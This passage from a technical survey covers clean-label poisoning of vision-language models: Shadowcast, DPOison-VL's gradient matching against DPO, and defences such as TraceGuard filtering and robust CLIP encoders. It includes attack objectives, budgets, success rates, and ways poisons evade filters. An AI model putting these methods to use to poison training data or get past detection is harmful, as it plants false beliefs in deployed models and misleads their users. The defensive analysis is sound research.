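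The mismatch was small. In a separate comparison, the typical Shadowcast poison had lower CLIP agreement than the typical clean pair, but a threshold that flagged 5% of clean pairs flagged only 2% of the poisons. Ordinary captions are often vague or incomplete, so many clean pairs match no better than a poison.

However, these tests probably did not use the attacked encoder. TraceGuard defaults to a smaller CLIP model than the one in LLaVA-1.5, and VDC's language model has its own encoder. If the collision does not carry over to that encoder, the sample would look to VDC like a fuel light with a truthful text, as it would to a person. A defender who knows which encoder the finished model will use should run the check with that one, though no published test seems to show how well this works.

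TraceGuard's comparison of each example with its neighbours was far more effective. One of its measures goes from an example to similar pictures and then to examples with similar texts, repeats this in the opposite order, and checks whether both walks end in the same place. At a 5% false-alarm rate, this measure alone caught 90% of the Shadowcast poisons. The poisons also became easier to distinguish as Li and colleagues raised the attack's success rate from 10% to 97% without changing the number of poisons.

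The complete filter removed every Shadowcast poison and 7.39% of the clean examples. The attack's success rate after training fell from 97.17% to 0.17%. Accuracy on the clean task also fell, from 90.17% to 72.00%. The loss of clean examples did not cause this drop, since accuracy fell even further, to 69.50%, when Li and colleagues removed only the poisons.

Nobody has reported testing TraceGuard on BadReward, where it might do worse. The altered portrait's nearest neighbours would be images of old men with glasses, and their prompts would also mention old men, so the two walks could end in much the same place.

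### Asking a second encoder

A developer can also check images with a second encoder, since a poison made for one encoder should be represented differently by another. Their features are not directly comparable, but the developer can compare which images each encoder places nearest to a given image. If one encoder places a portrait among men with glasses and the other places it among men without, someone should examine the portrait more closely.

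Neither Duan and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested this comparison directly. The 2025 version of BadReward only proposed checking rewards against other models. Li and colleagues did rerun TraceGuard with different encoders, one at a time, and its results on Shadowcast varied widely.

| Encoder used by TraceGuard | Poisons removed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 100% | 7.39% |
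| SigLIP Base | 100% | 7.39% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 100% | 49.90% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 3% | 11.28% |
| CLIP RN50 | 2% | 5.09% |

The two failures would make sense if the collision did not carry over to those encoders, because the poison's features would then match its truthful text and leave no mismatch to find. SigLIP's success is harder to explain this way, because it was trained separately from CLIP. The identical clean-removal rates for SigLIP and the default encoder suggest that shared wording may have determined which examples were removed, since TraceGuard's last step can select every example containing a suspicious phrase. The table therefore shows that the choice of encoder matters a great deal, but not how well comparing two encoders would work.

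Some developers now use VLMs instead of people to judge preference pairs, which could provide a second view without extra checking. A judge with a different encoder might interpret the portrait as people do and prefer it for its quality, and the attack would then proceed as before. A judge with the attacked encoder might detect glasses that the prompt never requested and rate the picture lower. Duan and colleagues tested neither case.

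An attacker who knows about such checks can try to satisfy them, but this may weaken the poison. Li and colleagues altered poisoned images, within a budget of 8 steps, to make their picture and text neighbours agree. Without any filtering, this reduced the success rate of MP-Nav, an attack that swaps one concept for another, from 94.33% to 3.89%. A different attack, which uses a trigger word, avoided detection while losing much less of its strength. When its poisons used two alternative wordings, TraceGuard caught only 12.67% of them rather than all, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.55% to 16.49%.

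## DPOison-VL: preference training where feature collision fails

Preference training is also common for VLMs, which usually learn from a choice between two written answers to a question about one picture. Chengtao Jian and Kai Yang attacked this training in *DPOison-VL* by altering only the pictures. Their attack succeeded on up to 98% of test images, but feature collision, which they ran for comparison, mostly failed.

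### Every answer true, every preference correct

One poisoned example contains a photograph of Joe Biden, the question "Who is this person?", a chosen answer that names Biden and a rejected answer that names Donald Trump. A reviewer would agree with the choice. But the attacker has altered the photograph, within a pixel budget of 8, so that training on it makes the model more likely to name Biden when shown an ordinary photograph of Trump. In the other two tasks, pictures of blue cars should make the model call red cars blue, and pictures of green traffic lights should make it call red ones green.

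Jian and Yang attacked two sizes each of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, open models about two years newer than LLaVA-1.5. The clean training set had 12,283 preference pairs, so a poison rate of 2% meant about 246 poisoned pairs. They trained the models with DPO, which minimises this loss for each pair:

−log σ(β × m), where m = log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻))

The chosen answer is y⁺ and the rejected one is y⁻. The probability the model now gives an answer is π, the probability it gave before training is π₀, and σ is the same function as in the reward-model loss. The constant β was 0.1. If training makes the chosen answer twice as probable as before and the rejected one half as probable, m rises from 0 to 1.39 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63.

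Because m measures only change, it starts at zero for every pair, including those the model already gets right. Even an unaltered photograph of Biden would therefore push the model towards "Biden" and away from "Trump". The attacker still needs the designed alterations, because this push appears to carry over only rarely to photographs of other people. When Jian and Yang replaced these alterations with random noise, the trained model identified Trump as Biden in only 2.5% of test images.

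### Matching the update instead of the features

A collision helps the attacker only because of the weight updates it causes. In *Witches' Brew*, an attack on image classifiers, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) targeted those updates directly. An attacker who could add the target picture to the training set with a false label would push the weights in the desired direction. A clean-label attacker cannot use a false label, but can compute that direction and alter correctly labelled pictures until training on them pushes the weights the same way.

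The quantity to minimise is

1 − cos(gₜ, gₚ) = 1 − (gₜ · gₚ) / (‖gₜ‖ ‖gₚ‖)

where gₜ is the gradient from the target picture with the false label and gₚ is the sum of the gradients from the poisons with their true labels. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Geiping and colleagues matched only the direction because the size of the gradients varies too much during training for a poison to match it throughout.

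For example, suppose a model has two weights and the attacker wants the update (0, 1). The low-fuel poison in the earlier toy case produced the update (0.05, 0.90), which has a cosine of 0.998 with the desired one. A good collision therefore also matches gradients when the encoder is frozen. But two poisons with the updates (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) add up to exactly (0, 1), although each alone has a cosine of only 0.71. Neither poison needs encoder features similar to the target's for this to work.

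Gradient matching has the greatest advantage over feature collision when the victim trains every layer, because training can then undo a collision. Geiping and colleagues compared the methods on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and a pixel budget of 16. Gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 1.25% for the feature-collision objective and 3.75% for the Bullseye Polytope objective. In the victim's feature space, the successful poisons stayed among clean images of their own class, so they were not hidden collisions.

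The attack also worked on full-sized ImageNet training. With a budget of 8 and 0.05% of the images altered, it succeeded against a ResNet-18 in 80% of trials. The attacker needed one trained network of the victim's type, but not the victim's starting weights or the rest of the training data.

### Gradient matching for preferences

Jian and Yang replaced the false label with a preference margin, which they measured on a few hundred ordinary photographs of Trump. The margin is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for "Biden", averaged over the photographs, where a score is the answer's log-probability adjusted for length. When the margin is negative, the model prefers the attacker's answer on average. They computed which change to the weights would lower the margin fastest, then altered each Biden photograph until its DPO update pointed in that direction.

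This attack requires much more access than Shadowcast, which needs only the vision encoder. The attacker has to compute gradients through the language model too, using the exact weights the victim will start training from. Those weights are public for open models, but the attacker also needs the right kind of question and answers and has to anticipate that the victim will use DPO. The attack takes more computation as well, because the attacker has to calculate how each pixel changes the training update, which is itself a gradient.

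Jian and Yang then estimated how much a single training step on each altered pair would lower the margin and kept the pairs with the highest scores. They also derived a condition under which the poisons are certain to make the average margin negative. If p is the average score of the poisons, c that of the clean pairs and κ a threshold that depends on the model and the length of training, the poison rate has to exceed

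(κ − c) / (p − κ)

With c = 0 and κ = 1, a poisoning rate above 2% is enough when p = 51, but the rate has to exceed 4% when p = 26, so weaker poisons have to be more numerous. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, so the formula is better for explaining this trade-off than for predicting an actual rate.

### Collision against its rivals

This table gives the attack success rates on Qwen3-VL-2B. The poison rate was 5% for cars and 2% for the other tasks. Each figure is an average over three runs, with 200 test images per task.

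| Training data | Trump called Biden | Red car called blue | Red light called green |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean pairs only | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Random noise | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Feature collision | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Gradient matching, pairs chosen at random | 74.2% | 59.5% | 91.8% |
| Gradient matching, best pairs chosen | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Openly swapped preferences | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |

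The last row gives the results when Jian and Yang used unaltered photographs of the targets and marked the false answer as the better one. Gradient matching did about as well without any false preferences. It led on the car task by five test images out of 200, which is too few to show that it is the stronger method there.

Choosing the best pairs added only 6 or 7 percentage points, so selection does not explain the gap between gradient matching and collision. On the two colour tasks, collision performed almost the same as random noise.

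The poisoned model still named Biden correctly in 86.0% of his photographs, compared with 88.5% after clean training, and its scores on two general benchmarks hardly changed. The attack also worked on longer answers. When Jian and Yang repeated Shadowcast's junk-food task with 2% poisons, Qwen3-VL-2B described junk food as healthy in 97.0% of test images.

### Why did collision fail?

The equivalence argument for Shadowcast implies that a perfect collision with a frozen encoder should work as well as a swapped preference. Swapped preferences succeeded 83.8% of the time and collision 12.5%, so probably either the features did not match or the encoder changed. Jian and Yang did not investigate which, and the explanations below are inferences from their appendix and other research.

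DPOison-VL suggests that collision is less effective for preference training because answers differ in meaning more subtly than class labels do. This is hard to reconcile with Shadowcast, in which Xu and colleagues succeeded with whole sentences and the same photographs of Biden and Trump. DPO itself is not an obvious cause either, since collision poisons worked well when Duan and colleagues attacked image generators trained with DPO. Collision also failed completely under ordinary fine-tuning in the BackdoorVLM benchmark.

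The encoder is unlikely to have changed during training and separated the features again. Jian and Yang trained with LoRA, and their appendix lists the seven kinds of layer they applied it to. In Qwen3-VL, only the language model has layers with those names, so the encoder and the merger stayed frozen unless the training software renamed the layers.

An incomplete match is more plausible. Jian and Yang say only that their baseline collides with features from the visual encoder, so they may have matched the final features and ignored the three intermediate levels that Qwen3-VL also uses. The language model would then still have received some information about the original picture.

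However, the intermediate features seem to matter little for questions about colour. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recoloured a red object in a photograph to blue, then gave several models, including Qwen3-VL-2B, features from the blue version at some levels and from the original at the others. When only the final features came from the blue version, answers about the object shifted towards "blue" by 41 percentage points more than answers about an unchanged object did. When only the intermediate features came from it, the difference was less than 1 point. A collision that matched the final features well should therefore have had some success with red cars, even if it ignored the intermediate features.

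But this evidence comes from a model that was already trained, and training might teach a model to use differences it previously ignored. Du and colleagues found that intermediate features can affect answers more when the final features are poor. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, conflicting intermediate features changed 20% of answers about the direction of stripes when the final features came from a sharp image, and 81% when they came from a slightly blurred one. An imprecise feature collision might leave the final features similarly unclear.

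The final features could also be harder to match than in LLaVA-1.5, where every image produces the same number of feature vectors and Shadowcast could compare them one by one. The encoder Qwen describes accepts images at their original sizes and produces more vectors for larger ones. An attacker therefore has to resize the images or average the vectors before comparing them, and two images can have the same average even when almost all their vectors differ.

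Finally, the feature-collision baseline may have been weak. Xu and colleagues ran 2,000 optimisation steps for each Shadowcast poison, while Jian and Yang report 200 for their own attack. If they also used 200 steps for the baseline, the optimisation may have stopped well before the features matched closely.

The most likely explanation is that the final features did not match closely enough, either because the optimisation was too short or because the encoder is harder to steer. Measuring how much of the original feature distance remained would be a simple way to test this. Until someone reports that measurement, the 12.5% result shows that this version of collision failed, but it is weak evidence about how a carefully adapted version would perform.

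Gradient matching avoids much of this difficulty because it accounts for every level that the language model uses and can ignore anything irrelevant to the answer. To make a blue car resemble a particular photograph of a red car, a feature collision also has to match the car's shape, the street and the background. Gradient matching averages over many red cars and needs only the changes that affect what the model learns to say about their colour. With a frozen encoder, it still has to act through the features, but it doesn't have to copy those of any target. A poison can therefore have an almost unchanged image and accurate text without being a feature collision.

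### Almost unchanged, according to software

Jian and Yang call the alterations imperceptible, but they did not test this with human viewers. The poisons had a PSNR of 34.3 to 34.4 decibels, which means a typical change of about 5 steps per colour value, slightly larger than in BadReward. SSIM was 0.87 to 0.90, and LPIPS was 0.15 to 0.24, at least twice Nightshade's limit. None of these scores shows whether a viewer would notice the changes.

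They also had a language model, GPT-6-luna, judge whether each altered picture kept the meaning of the original. The result supports the claim that the answers remained true, which matters for a clean-label attack. It doesn't show that the changes were invisible, because a visibly grainy picture of a blue car still shows a blue car and would pass the test.

The same model also scored the trained VLMs' answers, and Jian and Yang did check those scores against their own judgments. Their counts of successful attacks on Qwen3-VL-2B were within 2.5 percentage points of the scoring model's.

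### Crops, compression and filters

To test cropping, Jian and Yang replaced each poison with a randomly cropped or resized copy before training. The identity attack still succeeded about 90% of the time at a poison rate of 3%, and the traffic-light attack did about as well at 4%. This was a fairly mild test, because each poison had one fixed copy, whereas many developers crop a picture differently every time they use it. In Witches' Brew, random cropping and flipping by the victim reduced the success rate from 100% to 32.5%. The rate rose to 91.25% when the attacker simulated those changes while making the poisons.

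JPEG compression was a better defence against the car attack, which then had limited success even at high poison rates. The traffic-light attack needed more poisons after compression but could still succeed, and the identity attack remained strong at moderate rates. It is unclear why the car poisons were so fragile, though they were also the least effective without compression.

Three filters that look for isolated images in CLIP's feature space hardly worked. When the most suspicious 10% of images were discarded, the best filter removed 12.9% of the poisons and the other two removed less than 1%. Discarding images at random would remove 10%. The poisons, a few hundred pictures of blue cars or green lights, are probably less isolated than the varied photographs around them.

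The filters were also handicapped because they used CLIP instead of Qwen3-VL's own encoder and checked only the images. Jian and Yang did not test a filter that compares images with their texts, like the one that removed every Shadowcast poison.

Geiping and colleagues tried differentially private training, a defence that does not require detecting the poisons. It adds noise to the gradients, which limits what a model can learn from any single example. Reducing the success of gradient matching on CIFAR-10 to below 15% this way lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

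Training a different model from the one the attacker expected weakened the attack more than the filters did, but didn't eliminate it. Jian and Yang made poisons on Qwen3-VL-2B and used them to train the other three models. The attack success rate was 12.5% to 20.5% on the identity and car tasks and 41% to 59% on traffic lights. With unaltered pictures, the success rate for the same pairs never exceeded 0.5%, so the effect of the alterations had carried over to other encoders and language models.

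## Robust CLIP: encoders trained to resist small image changes

Every collision in the earlier cases relied on small pixel changes greatly altering the encoder's features. Filters and human reviewers try to find the resulting poisons. A developer could instead remove the weakness by using a robust encoder, a vision encoder trained so that small pixel changes barely alter its features.

### How far a poison can travel

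Let D be the distance between the features of the base image b and those of the target t. Let r be the furthest that any change within the pixel budget can move the base image's features. A poison x can therefore end up at most r from where it started, which leaves it at least D − r from the target:

‖F(x) − F(t)‖ ≥ D − r

The distances in this example are invented. Suppose a photograph of a low-fuel light and one of a check-engine light are 10 apart. If r is 12, the inequality allows an exact match, although the attacker may not find one. If r is 2, every possible poison stays at least 8 from the target.

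Reducing r doesn't help if D shrinks by the same factor. An encoder that divided all its features by 10 would reduce r from 12 to 1.2, but it would also reduce D from 10 to 1, and a language model could learn to use the smaller numbers just as easily. A robust encoder therefore has to keep altered copies of the same picture close together while keeping pictures of different things far apart.

The attacker can also reduce D by choosing which images to pair. Shadowcast uses about 200 photographs of each concept, which allow about 40,000 pairs of base and target, and an attacker facing a robust encoder could pick the closest pair instead of pairing at random. If that pair were only 3 apart, an r of 2 would let the poison get within 1 of its target. Two dashboard symbols are probably closer than a car and a banana, so the same encoder would protect them less.

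A poison whose features move only part of the way from the base to the target can still do some harm. Suppose a robust encoder limits the poison in the background section's toy case to a fifth of the way, so that its features are (0.8, 0.2) instead of (0.05, 0.95). The poison's first update to the weight on engine features is then 0.04 instead of 0.90.

Suppose the training set also contains one correctly captioned check-engine light for each poison, and the weight on fuel features is held at 1. An engine weight of 0 is correct, and a weight of 1 completes the false association. Long training leaves the engine weight at about 0.04, compared with 0.47 for the original poison. The attacker would need about 23 times as many poisons for the same effect. Without correct examples, though, enough training would still raise the weight to 1.

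### Pushing the features away and pulling them back

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) made a robust version of the CLIP encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses. Their method, FARE, starts from the pretrained CLIP encoder and keeps an unchanged copy as a reference.

For each ImageNet photograph x, projected gradient descent takes ten steps to find an altered copy z whose features are as far as possible from the reference features of x. Training then adjusts the encoder's weights to bring the features of z back towards the reference. The loss is

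max over z of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², subject to |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

where φ is the encoder in training and φ₀ is the untouched copy.

This resembles the search in a collision attack, but it pushes the features away from their correct position instead of towards a chosen target. Training against the largest movement in any direction should also protect against targets the developer never thought of.

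The method needs no labels or captions. Schlarmann and colleagues made two training passes over ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP. They trained one version with a pixel budget of 2 and another with 4.

Comparing with the original features stops the encoder from shrinking all its outputs. It also connects the loss to the distance argument. Suppose the features of the base and target images, and of any permitted alteration of them, stay within s of the original CLIP features of the unaltered images. If the two images were D apart in the original CLIP, a poison made from the base image stays at least D − 2s from the target, because the poison's features and the target's can each shift by up to s. For example, if D is 10 and s is 2, the remaining distance is at least 6.

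For real pictures this is only a rough guide. Training reduces the average loss over ImageNet, so s may be larger for a photograph of a dashboard. Ten steps also may not find the worst alteration. Schlarmann and colleagues computed the loss only on the one feature list in which CLIP summarises the whole picture, whereas LLaVA uses the separate lists for the 576 squares. Including those lists in the loss took more memory and did not improve results in early experiments.

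### Replacing the encoder without retraining

The unaltered picture is one of the permitted choices of z, so a low loss means that the new encoder gives ordinary pictures nearly the same features as the original encoder did. LLaVA's projector and language model were trained on the original features, so a developer can replace the encoder without changing either.

An earlier method, TeCoA (Mao et al., 2023), does not preserve the features in this way. It uses ImageNet's labels and CLIP's ability to compare a picture with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". During training, it alters each picture as an attacker would, to lower the correct phrase's score, and then trains the encoder to raise that score.

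Schlarmann and colleagues identified two problems with this approach. Training uses only the ImageNet classes, so it can badly distort the features of anything else. The score also depends on the direction of the feature list but not its size, so doubling every number leaves the score unchanged, even though a projector built for the original numbers would then receive values twice as large.

Robust CLIP can defend against collision poisons only if the developer installs it before training on the poisoned data. If the developer trains with ordinary CLIP and installs the robust version afterwards, the language model will already have learned to describe check-engine features as low fuel. The robust encoder gives real check-engine lights almost the same features as ordinary CLIP does, so the false answers would probably remain.

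### What attacks could still do

Schlarmann and colleagues put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5 and attacked 500 pictures per test, changing each colour value by up to 4 steps to make the model's answers as bad as possible. The caption scores in this table measure how closely the model's captions match those written by people, and higher is better.

| Encoder | Budget in training | Caption score, unaltered | Caption score, attacked | Correct answers, unaltered | Correct answers, attacked |
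|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary CLIP | – | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2 | 98.4 | 30.3 | 66.9% | 21.8% |
| FARE | 2 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| TeCoA | 4 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE | 4 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

FARE kept more of LLaVA's ordinary ability than TeCoA did at the same budget, and was about as robust or more so. But attacks still cut even the best version's caption score by more than half.

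A poisoner needs the model to give a particular wrong answer, which was much harder to achieve against the robust encoders. Schlarmann and colleagues chose six phrases, including one telling the user to sell their stocks, and tried to make LLaVA produce each of them on 25 pictures. With ordinary CLIP, all 150 attacks succeeded, even with a budget of 2. With the encoders trained at a budget of 4, no attack succeeded at a budget of 2 or 4. With the encoders trained at a budget of 2, a few attacks succeeded at a budget of 4 (2.0% for FARE and 3.3% for TeCoA). Zero successes in 150 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%.

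These attacks ran for 10,000 steps. The researchers found that attacks of 500 steps were much less successful, so testing with too few steps could make an encoder look safer than it is.

Robust encoders did best against attackers who did not know about them. When LLaVA used the stronger FARE encoder, its captions for pictures altered to attack LLaVA with ordinary CLIP scored 105.3, about the same as its captions for unaltered pictures. A collision designed for ordinary CLIP would probably fail in the same way. A developer could also look for poisons by comparing each picture's features in the two encoders, which should differ much more for a poison than for a clean picture.

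Robust training lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Across 13 classification datasets, average accuracy fell from 73.1% with ordinary CLIP to 67.0% with FARE trained at 2 and 61.1% with FARE trained at 4. The figures for TeCoA were 60.0% and 54.2%. The loss varied widely between datasets. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures in ten classes, accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3% with the stronger FARE encoder. LLaVA's accuracy on questions about writing in pictures fell from 37.1% to 27.6%. Some loss is expected because a robust encoder has to give up non-robust features that help on ordinary pictures.

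### Stronger encoders in 2025 and 2026

Many researchers still adapt an already trained CLIP, because this takes much less compute than training a robust one from scratch, as *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) points out. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also trains the encoder once and then puts it into LLaVA. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes two alternatives, one that trains the prompts that accompany the images and one that tries to counter attacks at inference without any training. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) combines FARE with a text encoder that resists small spelling changes, but that encoder would not help against a poisoned image with an accurate caption.

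The biggest improvements have come from training on attacked pictures from the start. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained a CLIP model this way on a very large web dataset. During training, an attack altered each picture to match the wrong captions, and the encoder learned to match it with the right one. With a budget of 4, the model classified 60.0% of attacked ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 35.4% for FARE and 42.5% for TeCoA. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 74.8%, close to ordinary CLIP's 76.6%. However, the new encoder was also larger and learned from different data, so the training method may not explain the whole improvement.

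Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, made a fairer comparison by using a robustly pre-trained encoder the same size as LLaVA's CLIP. They also tested a budget of 8, the same as Shadowcast's. The table gives averages over two captioning tests and four question-answering tests. The stronger attack tried several reference answers and ran again on the pictures the first attempt had failed to break.

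| Encoder | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Captions, stronger attack | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attacked | Questions, stronger attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 12.5% | 0% |
| FARE, trained at 4 | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| Robustly pre-trained | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |

Malik and colleagues argue that FARE is limited because it has to stay close to CLIP's original features. The pre-trained encoder doesn't have this limit, but its features differ from CLIP's, so a developer has to train the projector and language model to use them. This is less of a problem for someone building a new VLM than for someone adapting a finished one.

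Training the rest of the VLM on attacked pictures can also help, but only if the encoder is already robust. When Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA this way with ordinary CLIP, its average caption score on unaltered pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the stronger attack still reduced its scores to zero. Wang and colleagues had seen the same kind of failure. With the robust encoder, this training raised accuracy under the stronger attack from 25.9% to 30.2%. Updating the encoder as well, instead of freezing it, reduced the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

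Adding a robust encoder alongside an ordinary one does not seem to help. In a question-answering test from *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), a model with only a robust encoder answered 52.1% of questions correctly when attacked with a budget of 4. Adding ordinary CLIP as a second encoder reduced this to 32.6%, slightly below the 34.8% for ordinary CLIP alone. Presumably the attacker could fool the model through the weaker encoder while barely affecting the robust one.

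### Nobody seems to have tried it on collision poisons

All these experiments used images that an attacker had altered at inference time. Searches of the preprint literature found no test of a robust encoder against collision poisons in a VLM. The experiments by Xu and colleagues and in *DPOison-VL* did not include one.

The distance argument applies to both kinds of attack, because each needs a small image change to move the features. A collision should be harder in one respect, because it has to approach the features of a particular picture, while an attacker who wants LLaVA to say "sell your stocks" can use any features that produce those words. But a poisoner has an advantage, because training changes the language model. An alteration too weak to affect a finished model might still teach a model in training a false association over many examples, as in the toy case where nothing pulled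 the weight back.

Malik and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between the features of attacked and unaltered pictures after the projector, which gives a rough idea of how far features still move. It was 0.53 for ordinary CLIP and about 0.95 for their robust model. For two feature vectors of equal length, these similarities correspond to distances of 0.97 and 0.32 times that length.

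Whether 0.32 is small enough depends on how far apart the two concepts are. If two warning lights had a similarity of 0.9 (an invented figure), their distance would be 0.45, and moving 0.32 in the right direction would cover about 70% of it. Measuring the real distances between Shadowcast's base and target images in a robust encoder would be an easy first experiment.

### Poisons against robust classifiers

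The closest evidence comes from image classifiers. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) tested ordinary adversarial training and a variant designed to resist poisoning. The variant randomly splits each batch of training pictures into two groups. It runs a short poisoning attack on the first group, with pictures in the second as targets, then trains the network on both groups with their correct labels. This teaches the network to classify the targets correctly even when the batch contains poisons.

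The experiments used CIFAR-10 with a pixel budget of 16, twice Shadowcast's. The variant reduced the success rate of feature collision, as in "Poison Frogs", from 100% to 15%. The rate fell to 0% when the attacks simulated during training used gradient matching instead of collision. The next table gives results for Bullseye Polytope with 1% of the training images poisoned. Each success rate comes from 20 attempts.

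| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 92.0% |
| Random noise on training pictures | 90% | 90.5% |
| Adversarial training, budget of 8 | 5% | 77.8% |
| Adversarial training, budget of 16 | 5% | 59.0% |
| Training on simulated poisons | 10% | 88.6% |
| Same, but last layer retrained normally | 20% | 88.7% |
| Spectral signatures (a filter) | 0% | 92.1% |

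The second-to-last row most closely resembles a VLM with a frozen robust encoder. The lower layers had learned to resist poisons, but the developer then trained the last layer on poisoned data without a defence. Only 4 of the 20 attacks succeeded, although the attacker knew the robust network exactly. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be from about 6% to 44%.

Geiping and colleagues also plotted the features. The poisons clustered around the target in the undefended network but not in the robust one, as expected from the distance argument.

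The filter in the last row did even better, with no loss of accuracy. The test favoured it, because the researchers supplied the number of poisons to expect, and a large group of poisons aimed at one picture is fairly easy to find. Still, retraining the encoder may not always be the best defence.

Random noise hardly helped here, although Malik and colleagues found that adding noise at inference made ordinary CLIP about as hard to attack as a robust model. The two results are not directly comparable, but they are a reason not to assume that a defence against altered inputs will also stop poisons.

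### An attacker who knows about the encoder

Anyone can download a public robust encoder and optimise poisons against it. The distance argument allows for this, since r is the furthest that any alteration can move the features. But researchers estimate r by running attacks, and a better attack may find a larger value. Malik and colleagues' stronger attack, for example, did far more damage to FARE than their first one.

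Shadowcast's budget of 8 is also twice the largest budget used to train FARE. Malik and colleagues found that FARE gave some protection against targeted attacks with a budget of 4, but most attacks succeeded at 8. The robustly pre-trained encoder resisted attacks at 8 much better. A FARE encoder might therefore stop few Shadowcast poisons designed for it.

Evidence from classifiers is mixed on whether adversarial training stops attacks with budgets larger than the one used in training. Training with a budget of 8 stopped 19 of 20 attacks that used 16. But Geiping and colleagues also found that attackers could overcome training with small budgets by simulating the developer's alterations while making the poisons. The simulation helped only when the attacker's budget was larger than the training budget, so a developer should train with a budget at least as large as the one an attacker is likely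 to use.

An attacker can always use an even larger budget, but the poison then becomes easier to see, and people in the bird survey already spotted most 8-step alterations. The changes may also start to resemble the target, as they did when Ilyas and colleagues matched features in a robust network. Wang and colleagues noticed that ordinary attacks on their most robust model began to add writing to the pictures. A reviewer who might overlook faint grain in a picture of a low-fuel light would be more likely to notice the outline of an engine. A robust encoder could be useful even if it doesn't stop every collision, provided it forces attackers to make changes that people can recognise.

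### Costs, and the obstacles Shadowcast's authors expected

Xu and colleagues expected Geiping and colleagues' method to run into difficulties with loss functions, architectures, computation and performance. Even on a small classifier, training with simulated poisons in every batch took about five times as long as ordinary training.

FARE largely avoids the first two problems. Its loss involves only the encoder, so the developer need not run attacks through the language model, and the training is short. But Schlarmann and colleagues tested only models built on CLIP. Qwen3-VL has a different encoder and also uses features from that encoder's intermediate levels, so a robust version would probably have to keep the features at all those levels stable. A robust CLIP also would not stop Nightshade, which targets a generator's own image encoder. It might help against the 2025 version of BadReward,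 whose reward model used a frozen CLIP.

Robust pre-training protects better but takes more computation. Wang and colleagues say that adversarial training often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary training. Other developers can use a published robust encoder without repeating that work, although they still have to train a VLM around it.

Lost performance is now a smaller obstacle than it was in 2024. In Malik and colleagues' tests, the robustly pre-trained encoder lost about 4% of ordinary CLIP's average caption score on unaltered pictures, compared with about 13% for FARE. It lost more on questions about writing in pictures, where accuracy fell from 42.9% to 39.0%. Robust encoders may have trouble preserving small details such as letters, and a dashboard warning light is also a small symbol. A developer using one to protect a car assistant would have to check that it could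 still tell the lights apart.

### RoCLIP and SafeCLIP solve a different problem

Two other defences have similar names but protect CLIP itself from mismatched captions during its original training. RoCLIP regularly replaces each picture's caption with the best match from a random pool of captions, so the model is less likely to learn the false pairing. SafeCLIP first trains on pictures and texts separately, then trains on them together using only the pairs that seem to match.

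Neither method trains the encoder to ignore small pixel changes. An encoder that learned only from unpoisoned pairs could still give an altered image of a fuel light the features of a check-engine light. Both methods also take effect before the VLM is built, whereas a Shadowcast attacker poisons the data for a later stage.

RoCLIP's protection is incomplete even against mismatched captions. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) describes an attack that chooses its false captions more carefully. On one dataset, it succeeded 70.83% of the time against RoCLIP, compared with 33.33% for an older attack.
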